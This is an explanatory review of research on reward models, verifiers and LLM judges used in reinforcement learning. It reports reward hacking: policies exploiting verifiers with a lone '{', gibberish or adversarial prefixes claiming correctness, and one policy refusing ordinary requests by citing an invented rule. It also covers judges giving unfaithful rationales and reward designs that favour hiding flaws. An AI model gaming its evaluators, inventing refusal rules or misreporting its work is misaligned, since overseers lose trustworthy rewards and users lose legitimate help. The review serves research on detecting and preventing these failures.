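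If a strong model wrote the good response in a pair and a weak one wrote the bad response, a judge can pick the good one by recognizing the strong model's style. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by taking both responses from the same model. It sampled several GPT-4o responses to each of a set of difficult exam questions, puzzles, mathematics problems and programming tasks, and kept only the questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which left 350 pairs. A model that often fails a question will probably struggle to tell its own right answers from its wrong ones, so these pairs may be harder for GPT-4o than for other judges.

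*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives one correct response and three wrong ones for most of its 1,865 prompts, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Most of the prompts were unpublished questions from chatbot users. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench.

One part of the new benchmark tests both the order of the scores and the size of the gaps between them. For example, the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and an evaluator should score all of them above any wrong one. The evaluator also gets credit if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. An evaluator that fails the second test could push a policy toward "green" over "red" more strongly than it pushes the policy away from "brown".

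### Accuracy predicts selection better than training

Malik and colleagues checked whether reward models that score high on their benchmark are useful. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses from a fixed policy, on tests that included mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87.

Benchmark scores were a much weaker guide to training results. Malik and colleagues trained a policy against 17 reward models with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 points over nine tasks. Reward models with very low benchmark scores tended to train the policy poorly, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all raised its task average to roughly 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which had started from a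 different model than the policy had, hardly helped at all. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among the top reward models of 2024, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse results when used in training.

Choosing the best of 16 outputs is a mild form of optimization. By the formula from the 2022 scaling experiments, it shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of only about 1.8, and training can shift it much further. The PPO results may also understate the problem, because Malik and colleagues reported each policy at its best point during training, which leaves out any later collapse.

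### A more accurate verifier that the policy exploited

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) studied verifiers, evaluators that compare the policy's final answer with a known correct one. Fixed rules can do this with very high precision, meaning that nearly every answer they accept is right, but they have lower recall, the share of correct answers they accept. One popular rule-based verifier accepted only 78% of the correct answers on a difficult mathematics dataset. A rule may, for example, reject "45°" because the answer key has π/4.

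To recover these answers, Huang and colleagues had a small language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, recheck every answer the rule rejected. They did not train it for the task. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with both the rule and this model averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the rule alone.

The researchers next fine-tuned the small model on about 20,000 verification examples. On the answers that the rule had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But the policy trained with this better verifier reached only 55.6%. After about 450 iterations, the policy's reward rose sharply, while its scores from GPT-4o, the reference judge, kept falling. The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or with long gibberish, and the verifier accepted these as equivalent to the correct answer. In a similar experiment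 on general science questions, the policy's score fell from 36.4% before training to 35.9% after it.

Higher accuracy doesn't always bring this risk. General-Verifier, a more accurate model from another group, improved on the rule without any sign of hacking.

Huang and colleagues also tested the verifiers directly by giving them 13 kinds of worthless answers to 471 problems. The table shows the percentage of answers that each of four verifiers accepted for three of these kinds. An adversarial prefix is a sentence claiming that the answer is correct.

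| Verifier | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Adversarial prefixes | Did the policy exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before fine-tuning | 23.6 | 20.8 | 21.7 | No |
| Small model after fine-tuning | 29.5 | 10.6 | 35.0 | Yes |
| General-Verifier | 5.9 | 18.1 | 22.1 | No |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | No |

A developer could have used this test to choose xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing any reasoning first. (In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the evaluators without reasoning visibly failed, but those graded open-ended responses with no answer key.) The test doesn't explain the first two rows. Both versions of the small model accepted many worthless answers, and the fine-tuned version accepted gibberish half as often as the original, yet gibberish was one of the two exploits that the policy later found. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policies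 weren't strong enough to exploit the original version.

### Exposure

A policy can't learn an exploit that it never tries, and testing the evaluator alone doesn't measure what the policy tries. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) therefore measure both the rate at which the starting policy produces a certain pattern, such as a lone "{", and the evaluator's false-positive rate for that pattern. They multiply these rates by the number of responses in a training step to get the pattern's exposure, which is the expected number of rewards for that pattern per step at the start of training.

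Suppose a training step has 256 responses, as in the experiments. If the policy produces one pattern 3% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the pattern's exposure is 256 × 0.03 × 0.6, or about 4.6. A second pattern, produced 0.5% of the time and accepted 90% of the time, has an exposure of about 1.2. The first pattern is rewarded four times as often, even though the judge is more likely to accept the second when it appears. In the main experiments, the policy never exploited a pattern whose exposure was below 1.92.

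Both measurements take little compute. Lyu and colleagues estimated the first from 4,000 samples, about 5% of the number generated in one of their training runs, and the second by submitting the pattern as the answer to 471 problems.

Lyu and colleagues trained a policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. As in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the judges could see the correct answer. The 14 patterns under study appeared in only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses, too few for exploitation to start in a short run. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three starting policies. This let them vary how often the policy produced a pattern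 while keeping the judge the same, and so separate the effect of that frequency from the effect of the judge's errors.

The 36 main runs consisted of:

- 24 runs with four judges, three starting policies, and either hard or easy problems
- 9 runs with three further judges on hard problems, to see whether the findings carried over
- 3 runs without any planted patterns

Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that fit the pattern and passed the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks.

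### How good the predictions were

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. It first exploited the pattern with the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of those runs, and the pattern it produced most often in 2. In 5 runs, the first pattern it exploited was neither of these.

A second comparison, on the 24 runs with the first four judges, used the AUROC. This is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen pattern that the policy exploited above a randomly chosen one that it didn't, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for the false-positive rate and 0.847 for the policy's rate of producing the pattern. The first two are close partly because many of the patterns were almost never accepted by the judges, and either score can rule those out. Among the remaining patterns,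 the false-positive rate is much worse than exposure at predicting which one the policy will exploit.

Static accuracy scored only 0.379 as a predictor of exploitation. Lyu and colleagues treated less accurate judges as riskier, so a value below 0.5 means that exploitation was, if anything, more common with the more accurate judges. The comparison is a little unfair because accuracy gives every pattern in a run the same score, and four judges are too few to establish a trend.

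| Judge | Static accuracy | Runs on hard problems with exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B | 98.5% | 0 of 3 |
| Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier | 97.9% | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 96.7% | 3 of 3 |
| The same verifier before fine-tuning | 93.3% | 1 of 3 |

These runs also suggest an explanation for the puzzle that Huang and colleagues left. The fine-tuned verifier accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the original accepted it on 13%. The earlier test had averaged over many strings of empty symbols, which hid most of this difference. The original verifier's highest exposure exceeded 1.92 with only one of the three starting policies, and only that policy exploited the verifier. The strength of the policy can't explain the difference between the verifiers here, since both graded the same three policies.

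Twelve successes from three starting policies could still be partly due to luck, and planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test with six new starting policies and only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern and either the false-positive rate or the policy's own rate predicted the other. They recorded their predictions before training, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs.

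Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation will start. In the main runs, the step at which the first exploit took hold was about 280 divided by its exposure, so a pattern with an exposure of 4.6 would take about 60 steps. The recorded predictions gave wide ranges (steps 44 to 153 in one case). In all six new runs, exploitation started within the predicted range but before its midpoint.

Four more runs imitated a developer patching one exploit by using a fixed rule to reject one pattern throughout training. Exposure predicted which of the remaining patterns the model would exploit first in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern the model had exploited before, it delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps.

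### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues called a problem hard if the policy had solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and easy if it had solved it five to seven times. All the exploitation happened on hard problems. On easy ones, the policy did not exploit even patterns with an exposure of 9.4.

The judges weren't more lenient on the hard problems. They accepted 14.7% of the planted patterns in both sets. The difference comes from the way GRPO calculates advantages. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses in a group, each accepted response has an advantage of

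√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses on hard problems and about 65% on easy ones. This gives an accepted response an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and about 0.7 on easy ones. When a judge accepts a worthless answer to a hard problem, that answer is often one of very few accepted responses in its group, so the update reinforces it strongly.

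Since rejected attempts have negative advantages, a pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other responses. A pattern with a 60% false-positive rate does much better than the average response on hard problems but slightly worse on easy ones, where the judge accepts 65% of all responses, so training discourages it there. When Lyu and colleagues adjusted exposure for this effect, the AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.993.

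The hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. Developers can't avoid the danger by training only on easy problems, because a policy learns little from problems it already solves.

### What an exposure test can miss

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts the first exploit but not later ones. In one of the runs with two planted patterns, the policy first exploited a claim of authority that the judge accepted 61% of the time. Twenty steps later it also began to exploit a bogus explanation that the judge accepted 90% of the time, and by the end of training this had replaced the first pattern. The explanation's exposure before training was only 0.89. Once most outputs in a group use the first exploit, the group's average reward approaches 0.61, and only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can still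 become more common. A later pattern replaced the first in three of the six runs, each time with a starting exposure below 1.92, so low exposure before training does not rule out later exploitation.

The value 1.92 is also specific to these experiments, which used one small policy, 300 steps and 256 responses per step. None of the runs without planted patterns led to exploitation, but each run by Lyu and colleagues samples only 76,800 responses. The policy trained by Huang and colleagues found "{" without planting after sampling roughly 3.7 million. A pattern too rare to matter in a short experiment may have time to spread in a longer one, and larger policies may also behave differently.

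The most serious limit is that developers can only measure false-positive rates for patterns they have thought of. The 14 patterns came from earlier studies of verifiers, and people can easily recognize most of them as worthless. Few developers would have thought to list the strategy that Liu and colleagues discovered, in which a policy refused ordinary requests by citing an invented rule. Measuring that strategy's false-positive rate would also have required someone to label the refusals as bad, which the reference judge failed to do.

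### When the less accurate judge is the better teacher

Static accuracy can mislead for reasons other than exploitation. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small policies to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. A judge scored how far each response met a list of criteria for that question, and the reward was the weighted total. In one version the judge answered true or false for each criterion, and in the other it gave a rating from 0 to 10. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained policies on four test sets.

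With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings were less accurate than the true-or-false verdicts in all four settings but produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. With a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the ratings were more accurate in three of four settings but produced the better policy in only three of eight comparisons.

Part of the explanation is that GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If a judge rates every response one point too low, it becomes less accurate, but the advantages don't change. And when several responses correctly get the same verdict, the policy can't learn from it which of them is best. With four equally weighted criteria, true-or-false verdicts allow only five different rewards, while ratings allow 41.

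Zhang and colleagues measured this in two ways. The tie rate is the share of response pairs within a group that get the same reward. If six of eight responses get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which all the responses get the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from that group. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and the uniformity rate in seven, which fits the argument by Razin and colleagues that a reward model's scores need to vary for it to train a policy well.

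The evidence has some weaknesses. Most of the differences between policies were small. One of the largest was on a set of research questions, where the average score rose from 0.557 to 0.589. The two accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, because a rating gets partial credit for being close and a true-or-false verdict can't. GPT-OSS-120B, which graded the policies, was also one of the three models that supplied the correct labels, so its mistakes could affect both the labels and the policies' scores.

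Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that ties don't fully explain how well the trained policies score. When the judge wrote its verdict before its critique instead of after it, the resulting policies had the highest average score in 12 of 16 settings, although the tie rate didn't consistently fall. The benefit was clearest with the smaller judge. The researchers suggest that a weak judge can write an inaccurate critique and then base a wrong verdict on it, which can't happen when the verdict comes first.

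## Whether an evaluator's written reasons explain its verdicts

A judge that writes its verdict before its critique can't have based the verdict on the written critique. Yet in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, judges of this kind often trained slightly better policies. This is a problem for the common claim that generative judges are easier to audit than scalar reward models because people can read their reasons.

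A judge's written reasons help an auditor only if they are faithful, meaning that they describe what led the judge to its verdict. Even a good rationale may be unfaithful. For example, a judge that always picks the longer response might support its choice with accurate remarks about clarity, and an auditor who read them would not learn that length decided the verdict.

### Why correct verdicts allow bad reasons

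Suppose two judges compare two lists of career ideas, and each correctly picks list A in 80% of its judgments. The first judge's written reason is that list B includes advice to resign tomorrow with no other income. The second judge's reason is that list A has neater bullet points. If the reward depends only on the verdict, both judges have an expected reward of 0.8.

In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) state this formally. The expected reward is the average, over all the comparisons, of

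P(the judge gives the correct verdict)

The expression doesn't include the probabilities of the rationales that could accompany that verdict, so they can change in any way without affecting the reward. A proof checker can earn full reward for a correct low score while citing a flaw that doesn't exist. DeepSeekMath-V2 used an additional model to counter this.

Training favors reasoning that tends to lead to the correct verdict, but only weakly when a judge can easily be right by luck. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, point out that a mathematics problem has many possible answers, while a comparison has only two. Suppose a model reasons soundly 40% of the time and otherwise guesses. On comparisons, it is right 70% of the time, and 43% of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. On a problem with 1,000 plausible answers, only about 0.15%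 of its correct answers are lucky guesses.

The researchers compared judges' critiques with those that human annotators wrote for HelpSteer3. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed critiques for 26% of its correct verdicts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34%, and a 7B version of RM-R1 for 44%. On mathematics problems, models very rarely reached correct answers through invalid reasoning.

### Matching a judge's reasons to human ones

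Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), most of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, give an example in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. A user asked for ads for a product called Tips, built around the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a limit of 100 characters. Response A leaves out the product's name, adds hashtags and breaks the limit. Response B keeps to the limit and names the product, but omits the idea of playing in advance. The human expert preferred B.

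OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B. Its written reasons were that B used emoji, labeled its options clearly and had a heading with the words "Under 100 Characters", but they didn't mention that A was too long. The stronger o3 chose B as well, and its reasons included A's excess length and missing product name. If o3-mini's written reasons were its real ones, a policy trained against it could earn reward by putting an "Under 100 Characters" heading above ads of any length.

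To measure such differences, the researchers had GPT-5 split the written explanations in HelpSteer3 into separate points, dropping vague remarks and repetitions. They kept examples with three to seven points. The judge under test lists its reasons in order of importance, and another model scores from 0 to 1 how well each reason matches each human point. A reason can count toward only one human point, so a general statement such as "B follows the instructions better" can't count for the length, the name and the hashtags together. Rationale consistency is the total score of the best matching, divided by the number of human points and averaged over all examples. On the ads, o3 scored 0.75 and o3-mini scored 0.

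Of the 19 models tested, the best recovered only about 40% of the points humans made. More accurate models were generally more consistent, but o3-mini was almost 50% less consistent than o3 despite similar accuracy. The scores barely changed when a different model did the matching.

It's harder to say how bad a score of 0.4 is, because two human experts might also stress different points, and the test limits how many reasons a judge may list. If the limit is five and the expert made seven points, a judge can score at most 0.71, even if all its reasons match the expert's.

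### What training does to the reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues then trained judges with GRPO. When the reward depended only on whether the verdict was correct, rationale consistency fell from 25% to 21% on HelpSteer3 and from 24% to 17% on a separate set of creative-writing comparisons. They argue that checking evidence carefully is demanding and only weakly related to the reward, so the judge comes to rely on easier cues that predict the label almost as well. The share of the judge's reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% before training to 62% after.

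Their remedy multiplies two rewards:

reward = rationale score × verdict score

The verdict score is 1 or 0. The rationale score is average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come early in the judge's list. Suppose the expert made four points and the judge matched two of them. If the matches are the judge's first and third reasons, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If they are its third and fourth, the score is (1/3 + 2/4) / 4, or 0.21. When the reward is the product of the verdict and rationale scores, it is zero if no reasons match or if the verdict is wrong, however good the reasons are.

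This raised consistency on HelpSteer3 from 25% to 37%. On creative writing, consistency rose by only about one point, to 25%, so most of the improvement didn't carry over to a new kind of comparison. However, the new reward did prevent the decline.

The judges also became more accurate. The 14B judge scored 86.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 83.6% after verdict-only training, and 79.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 70.0%. When the researchers trained policies against the two versions of a 30B judge, the Arena-Hard-V2 score rose from 62.0% to 69.1% on creative writing and from 19.1% to 21.2% on the harder requests, though the confidence intervals for the harder requests overlap. The creative-writing result also calls for some caution, because the policy that learned to refuse ordinary requests scored high on this test too.

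### Other standards for a good reason

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask in *R-Align* whether a judge's rationale identifies the decisive points in a reference judgment. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic response but gives the bulleted list as its reason, which they call spurious correctness. R-Align gives a reward of 1 only when the verdict is correct and another model finds that the rationale agrees with the reference.

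Verdict-only training raised a 14B judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts that were spurious from 40.0% to 46.9%. R-Align reduced that share to 29.2%. Across two sizes of judge and three test sets, verdict-only training increased the spurious share in five of six cases. For the 8B judge on HelpSteer3, the share fell by about a percentage point.

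Lai and colleagues also looked for a measure that predicts how well a policy will perform. The share of examples with both a correct verdict and a matching rationale correlated with the policies' average scores at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the test set, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone. This share looks like a much better test to run before training than static accuracy, but the evidence comes from a small group of related judges, some of which the researchers had trained to do well on this measure.

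The references are another weakness. Gemini 3 Pro wrote them, and for two of the three test sets it was given the correct label and wrote reasons to fit it, so those references are themselves after-the-fact justifications. Gemini 3 Pro also did the matching and had the lowest spurious share of any model tested, although the researchers checked its matching against human annotators.

RM-NLHF, a method from Wang, Wang and colleagues, compares the judge's critique with the main points of a human one and ignores minor complaints. A correct verdict scores 1, plus a bonus if the two critiques overlap enough, so a correct verdict with poor reasons still scores 1, while R-Align would give it 0. In a small test on 49 critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the researchers' labels 92% of the time when it compared main points, but only 73% when they just asked it whether the critique was correct.

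Most datasets contain no human critiques, so RM-NLHF uses the examples that do have them to train another model to predict the combined reward. This model has to keep learning while the judge trains, because without updates its accuracy gradually fell as the judge's writing changed, much as a fixed evaluator's accuracy can fall when a policy adapts to it.

Sun and colleagues object to references in general. A rationale can differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it and rest on a false claim. Their method, Decision-Certificate Supervision (DeCert), needs no reference explanations and uses these criteria instead:

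- Soundness: the evidence supports the rationale's claims, and its conclusions follow from them. A conclusion counts as no more reliable than its weakest premise.
- Coverage: the rationale addresses the important differences between the responses. A language model lists up to six of these without seeing the rationale.
- Decision support: the verified points justify the verdict even if everything the rationale left out favors the other response.

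Decision support uses a weight for each criterion. For general requests, correctness and following instructions each get 0.30, completeness gets 0.25 and clarity gets 0.15. Suppose a rationale establishes only that A is much clearer. In the worst case, B wins on everything else, so the support for A is 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70. If the rationale instead establishes that A wins on correctness and following instructions, the support for A is at least 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20, so the verdict stands even if B wins on completeness and clarity.

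For each comparison, DeCert samples eight judgments. Even when all eight reach the correct verdict, it can pair the best-justified judgment with the worst-justified one. Direct preference optimization then trains the judge to prefer the better justification. The share of the judge's reasons with conclusions that didn't follow from their premises fell from 21.5% to 3.3%, but about a quarter of the reasons still included the claim that a response was more correct without citing evidence.

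The table compares each method with verdict-only training on the same data.

| Method | What counts as a good reason | Effect on the judge | Effect on a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied rewards (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | It matches single points in a human explanation | 30B: RM-Bench 84.9% to 87.1%, JudgeBench 75.7% to 82.0% | Creative writing 62.0% to 69.1% |
| R-Align (Lai and colleagues) | It identifies the decisive points in a reference written by a model | 14B: HelpSteer3 75.5% to 76.3% | Average of eight benchmarks 59.4 to 61.7 |
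| RM-NLHF (Wang, Wang and colleagues) | It overlaps with the main points of a human critique | 7B: average of seven benchmarks 61.6% to 63.4% | Won 52.3% of direct comparisons and lost 39.4% |
| DeCert (Sun and colleagues) | It is sound, covers the important issues and supports the verdict | 8B: RM-Bench 73.5% to 76.2%, JudgeBench 48.3% to 52.0% | Experiments focused on judging |

(The RM-NLHF paper reports an average of 64.8% for its 7B judge, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The starting models and tests differ too much to rank the methods. For example, JudgeBench scores in the DeCert row require a correct verdict in both orders.

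### Why approved reasons may not be the real ones

These gains don't show that the reasons led to the verdicts. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a grader that reads only the text can't distinguish genuine reasoning from a justification written afterwards.

Rewarding good reasons may even make them less informative. Before such training, a remark about the broken length limit is some evidence that the judge checked the length. Afterwards, the judge might make the remark because experts often make it and training reinforced it. When Wang, Liu and colleagues tried rewarding only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

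A poor match with human reasons doesn't prove that a judge's reasons are bad, either. In the ads example, a judge might prefer B because its ads urge the reader to get the product, which is a relevant reason that isn't on the expert's list. DeCert reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a language model selects the important issues and may miss some.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but the term implies more than they found. Alignment researchers usually use it for a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. A judge that praises emoji may just have learned that emoji often go with the preferred label, and its mistake is not evidence of a hidden goal. "Spurious correctness" fits the finding better because it implies no motive.

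### Testing whether the reasons matter

To find out whether a rationale affects the verdict, researchers have to change the rationale and see whether the verdict changes. Suppose a judge picks B in 90% of its judgments. A researcher replaces its rationale with one that argues for A and lets the judge write only the verdict. The verdict depends heavily on the written text if the judge now usually picks A, but only slightly if it still picks B nearly 90% of the time.

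*RFEval* (2026) applies a test of this kind to reasoning models. It counts a model's reasoning as faithful only if replacing the reasoning changes the model's stance or answer, and if the outputs before and after the change are each internally consistent. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding models for correct answers can raise accuracy without making the reasoning matter more to the answer. The models in that study solved problems rather than judging responses, but judges trained only on verdicts get the same kind of reward.

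*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested prompted judges without having them explain their verdicts. On hard comparisons, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly. For those few models, writing out reasons may have little effect on the verdict.

Changing a judge's rationale to see whether the verdict changes can't reveal a cause that acted before the judge began to write. For example, a label attached to a response might lead the judge to write reasons in the response's favor, and those reasons might then lead to the verdict. Replacing the rationale would change the verdict, so the judge would pass the test, even though the rationale never mentioned the label. Researchers can detect the label's influence only by changing the judge's input.

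In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five prompted judges on pairs of summaries that one model had written as paraphrases of each other, so neither was really better. They labeled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older kind of program, then swapped the labels without changing the summaries. The judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after the swap.

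Telling the judges to reason through fixed criteria barely helped. The rate fell to between 5% and 22% when the judges had to write notes quoting the texts and then score the summaries from those notes alone. Part of this improvement came from judges declaring ties, which they did for 82% to 94% of the pairs when they saw no labels. A tie is the right answer here, but the result is weaker evidence about pairs that differ in quality. Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries and reported no confidence intervals, and none of the judges was trained for the task.

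An auditor can also test a stated reason by editing the feature it names. For the ads, that would mean deleting the "Under 100 Characters" heading from B and having o3-mini compare the responses again. If o3-mini then chose B less often, the heading did affect its verdicts. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses this method to check explanations of a reward model's scores. It adds the named feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and the evidence is strongest when both edits move the score in the expected direction. Even an unfaithful rationale can be useful, because testing it this way takes little work.

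Sun and colleagues ran a related test on trained judges. They slightly edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then checked whether the judge's rationale changed with it. With DeCert, the share of rationales that updated their assessment rose from 64.5% to 88.9% for a Llama judge and from 87.2% to 93.4% for a Qwen judge. The share that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1% for Llama and from 30.5% to 7.3% for Qwen. These rationales change with the evidence, so they aren't fixed, all-purpose explanations. But the test doesn't show that the verdicts depend on the rationales, and the researchers acknowledge they haven't established that the rationales reflect how the judge decides.

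In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) edited the internal activations of 41 judges as they ran. Edits a little over halfway through the layers were enough to flip a verdict, and the researchers located pathways that carry the judges' biases toward position and length. An auditor could switch off the length pathway in a judge whose written reason for choosing a response was its clarity. If the verdict changed, that reason would be at best incomplete.

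The same work shows that a judge's activations can contain information missing from its verdicts. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which the better-looking answer is the worse one, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on the same judges' activations agreed 84.6% of the time, and 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. Mukherjee and Sitaram don't claim that the judges used this information to reach their verdicts. Their experiments measured verdicts but not written rationales, so they don't show whether a rationale would have revealed any of it.

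## Evaluators checked by other models

Developers who reward an evaluator for its reasons as well as its verdicts usually use another model to grade the reasons. Some systems add a model that argues against the policy, or an evaluator that keeps learning while the policy trains. Each addition can correct some of the evaluator's errors, but it also makes its own, which people then have to look for.

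### A model that grades the grader

A proof usually has no final answer that a program can compare with a key, so DeepSeek trained a verifier to grade proofs. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write candidate proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to those that were complete and rigorous, 0.5 to those with sound overall logic but small errors or omissions, and 0 to those with a fatal error.

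The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any flaws and gives one of these scores. Its reward was at first

format × score

Here "format" is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 if it doesn't, and "score" is 1 minus the distance between the verifier's score and the expert's. The verifier could therefore give a flawed proof the correct score of 0, flag a correct step as wrong, and still receive the full reward.

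To prevent this, experts also graded a set of the verifier's analyses, checking whether the flaws existed and whether they justified the score. The team trained a meta-verifier on these grades and added its output to the verifier's reward:

format × score × meta

If the meta-verifier detects an invented flaw and gives the analysis 0, the reward is 0, even when the verifier's score is right. With this reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted expert scores as accurately as before.

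The meta-verifier produced both quality figures, and the verifier had trained on the meta-verifier's grades. Some of the rise could therefore come from analyses that the meta-verifier scores too highly. Expert grades of the later analyses would show how much of the rise was real.

The team then trained a policy to write proofs, using the verifier's score as part of the reward. The policy also has to assess its own proof. If the output has the right form, the reward is

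0.76 × verifier's score for the proof + 0.24 × grade for the self-assessment

The self-assessment gets a high grade if its score is close to the verifier's and its analysis is good. When the verifier gives a proof 0.5, the policy's reward is at most 0.50 if it rates the proof as perfect, but can reach 0.62 if it reports the flaws. If the verifier misses a flaw and gives the proof 1, the policy can get a reward of 1.00 by also giving 1, but at most 0.88 by correctly giving 0.5. The reward therefore encourages the policy to report only the flaws that the verifier finds.

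### What the experts checked

As the policy improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed more time to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports a flaw several times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these assessments confirm it.
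3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the proof gets 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure supplied all the new labels. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks. The main weakness is in the third step, where a flawed proof gets a label of 1 if every analysis misses the flaw. Training then rewards the next verifier for missing the same flaw.

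The table lists who or what graded the main results.

| Result | Graded by |
|---|---|
| Scores for the first set of proofs | Experts |
| Analyses used to train the meta-verifier | Experts |
| Rise in analysis quality from 0.85 to 0.96 | Meta-verifier |
| Labels in the last two rounds | Verifier and meta-verifier |
| Lead over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems | Final verifier |
| Gains from repeated revision on 31 olympiad shortlist problems | Final verifier |
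| Proofs for three mathematics contests | Experts |

The contest results are the strongest evidence that the method works. Experts found that the system fully solved 20 of 24 problems, including 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. A verifier that mostly rewarded convincing but wrong answers is very unlikely to have produced these results.

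However, the experts graded only the highest-scoring proof for each problem from a long search that started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. Their grades don't show how often the verifier accepted a flawed proof during training. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is even weaker, because only DeepSeek's policy had trained on grades from closely related verifiers.

### What repeated checks can and can't catch

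DeepSeek's labels and its search both depend on running the same verifier many times. If one pass misses a certain flaw 40% of the time and the passes are independent, the probability that all eight of eight passes miss it is 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. But requiring all eight to accept a proof also means rejecting more sound proofs. If each pass wrongly rejects a sound proof 5% of the time, 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, of sound proofs are rejected.

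However, passes of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If the verifier can never detect 40% of flaws and always detects the others, eight passes miss 40%, just as one does. In an intermediate case, the verifier never detects 10% of flaws and each pass misses a third of the others, so one pass still misses 40%. Eight passes miss about 10%, and adding more would barely reduce that.

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that accepts a proof only if a verifier accepts it in all eight passes. They trained the 35-billion-parameter verifier mostly on expert-annotated proofs and tested the rule on undergraduate and doctoral-level proofs. The table shows results for 94 proofs held out of training. The last column shows the results expected if the passes were independent and equally likely to err on every proof.

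| | One pass | Eight passes | Eight independent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs accepted | 23.0% | 15.0% | under 0.001% |
| Sound proofs accepted | 81.4% | 79.4% | 19.3% |

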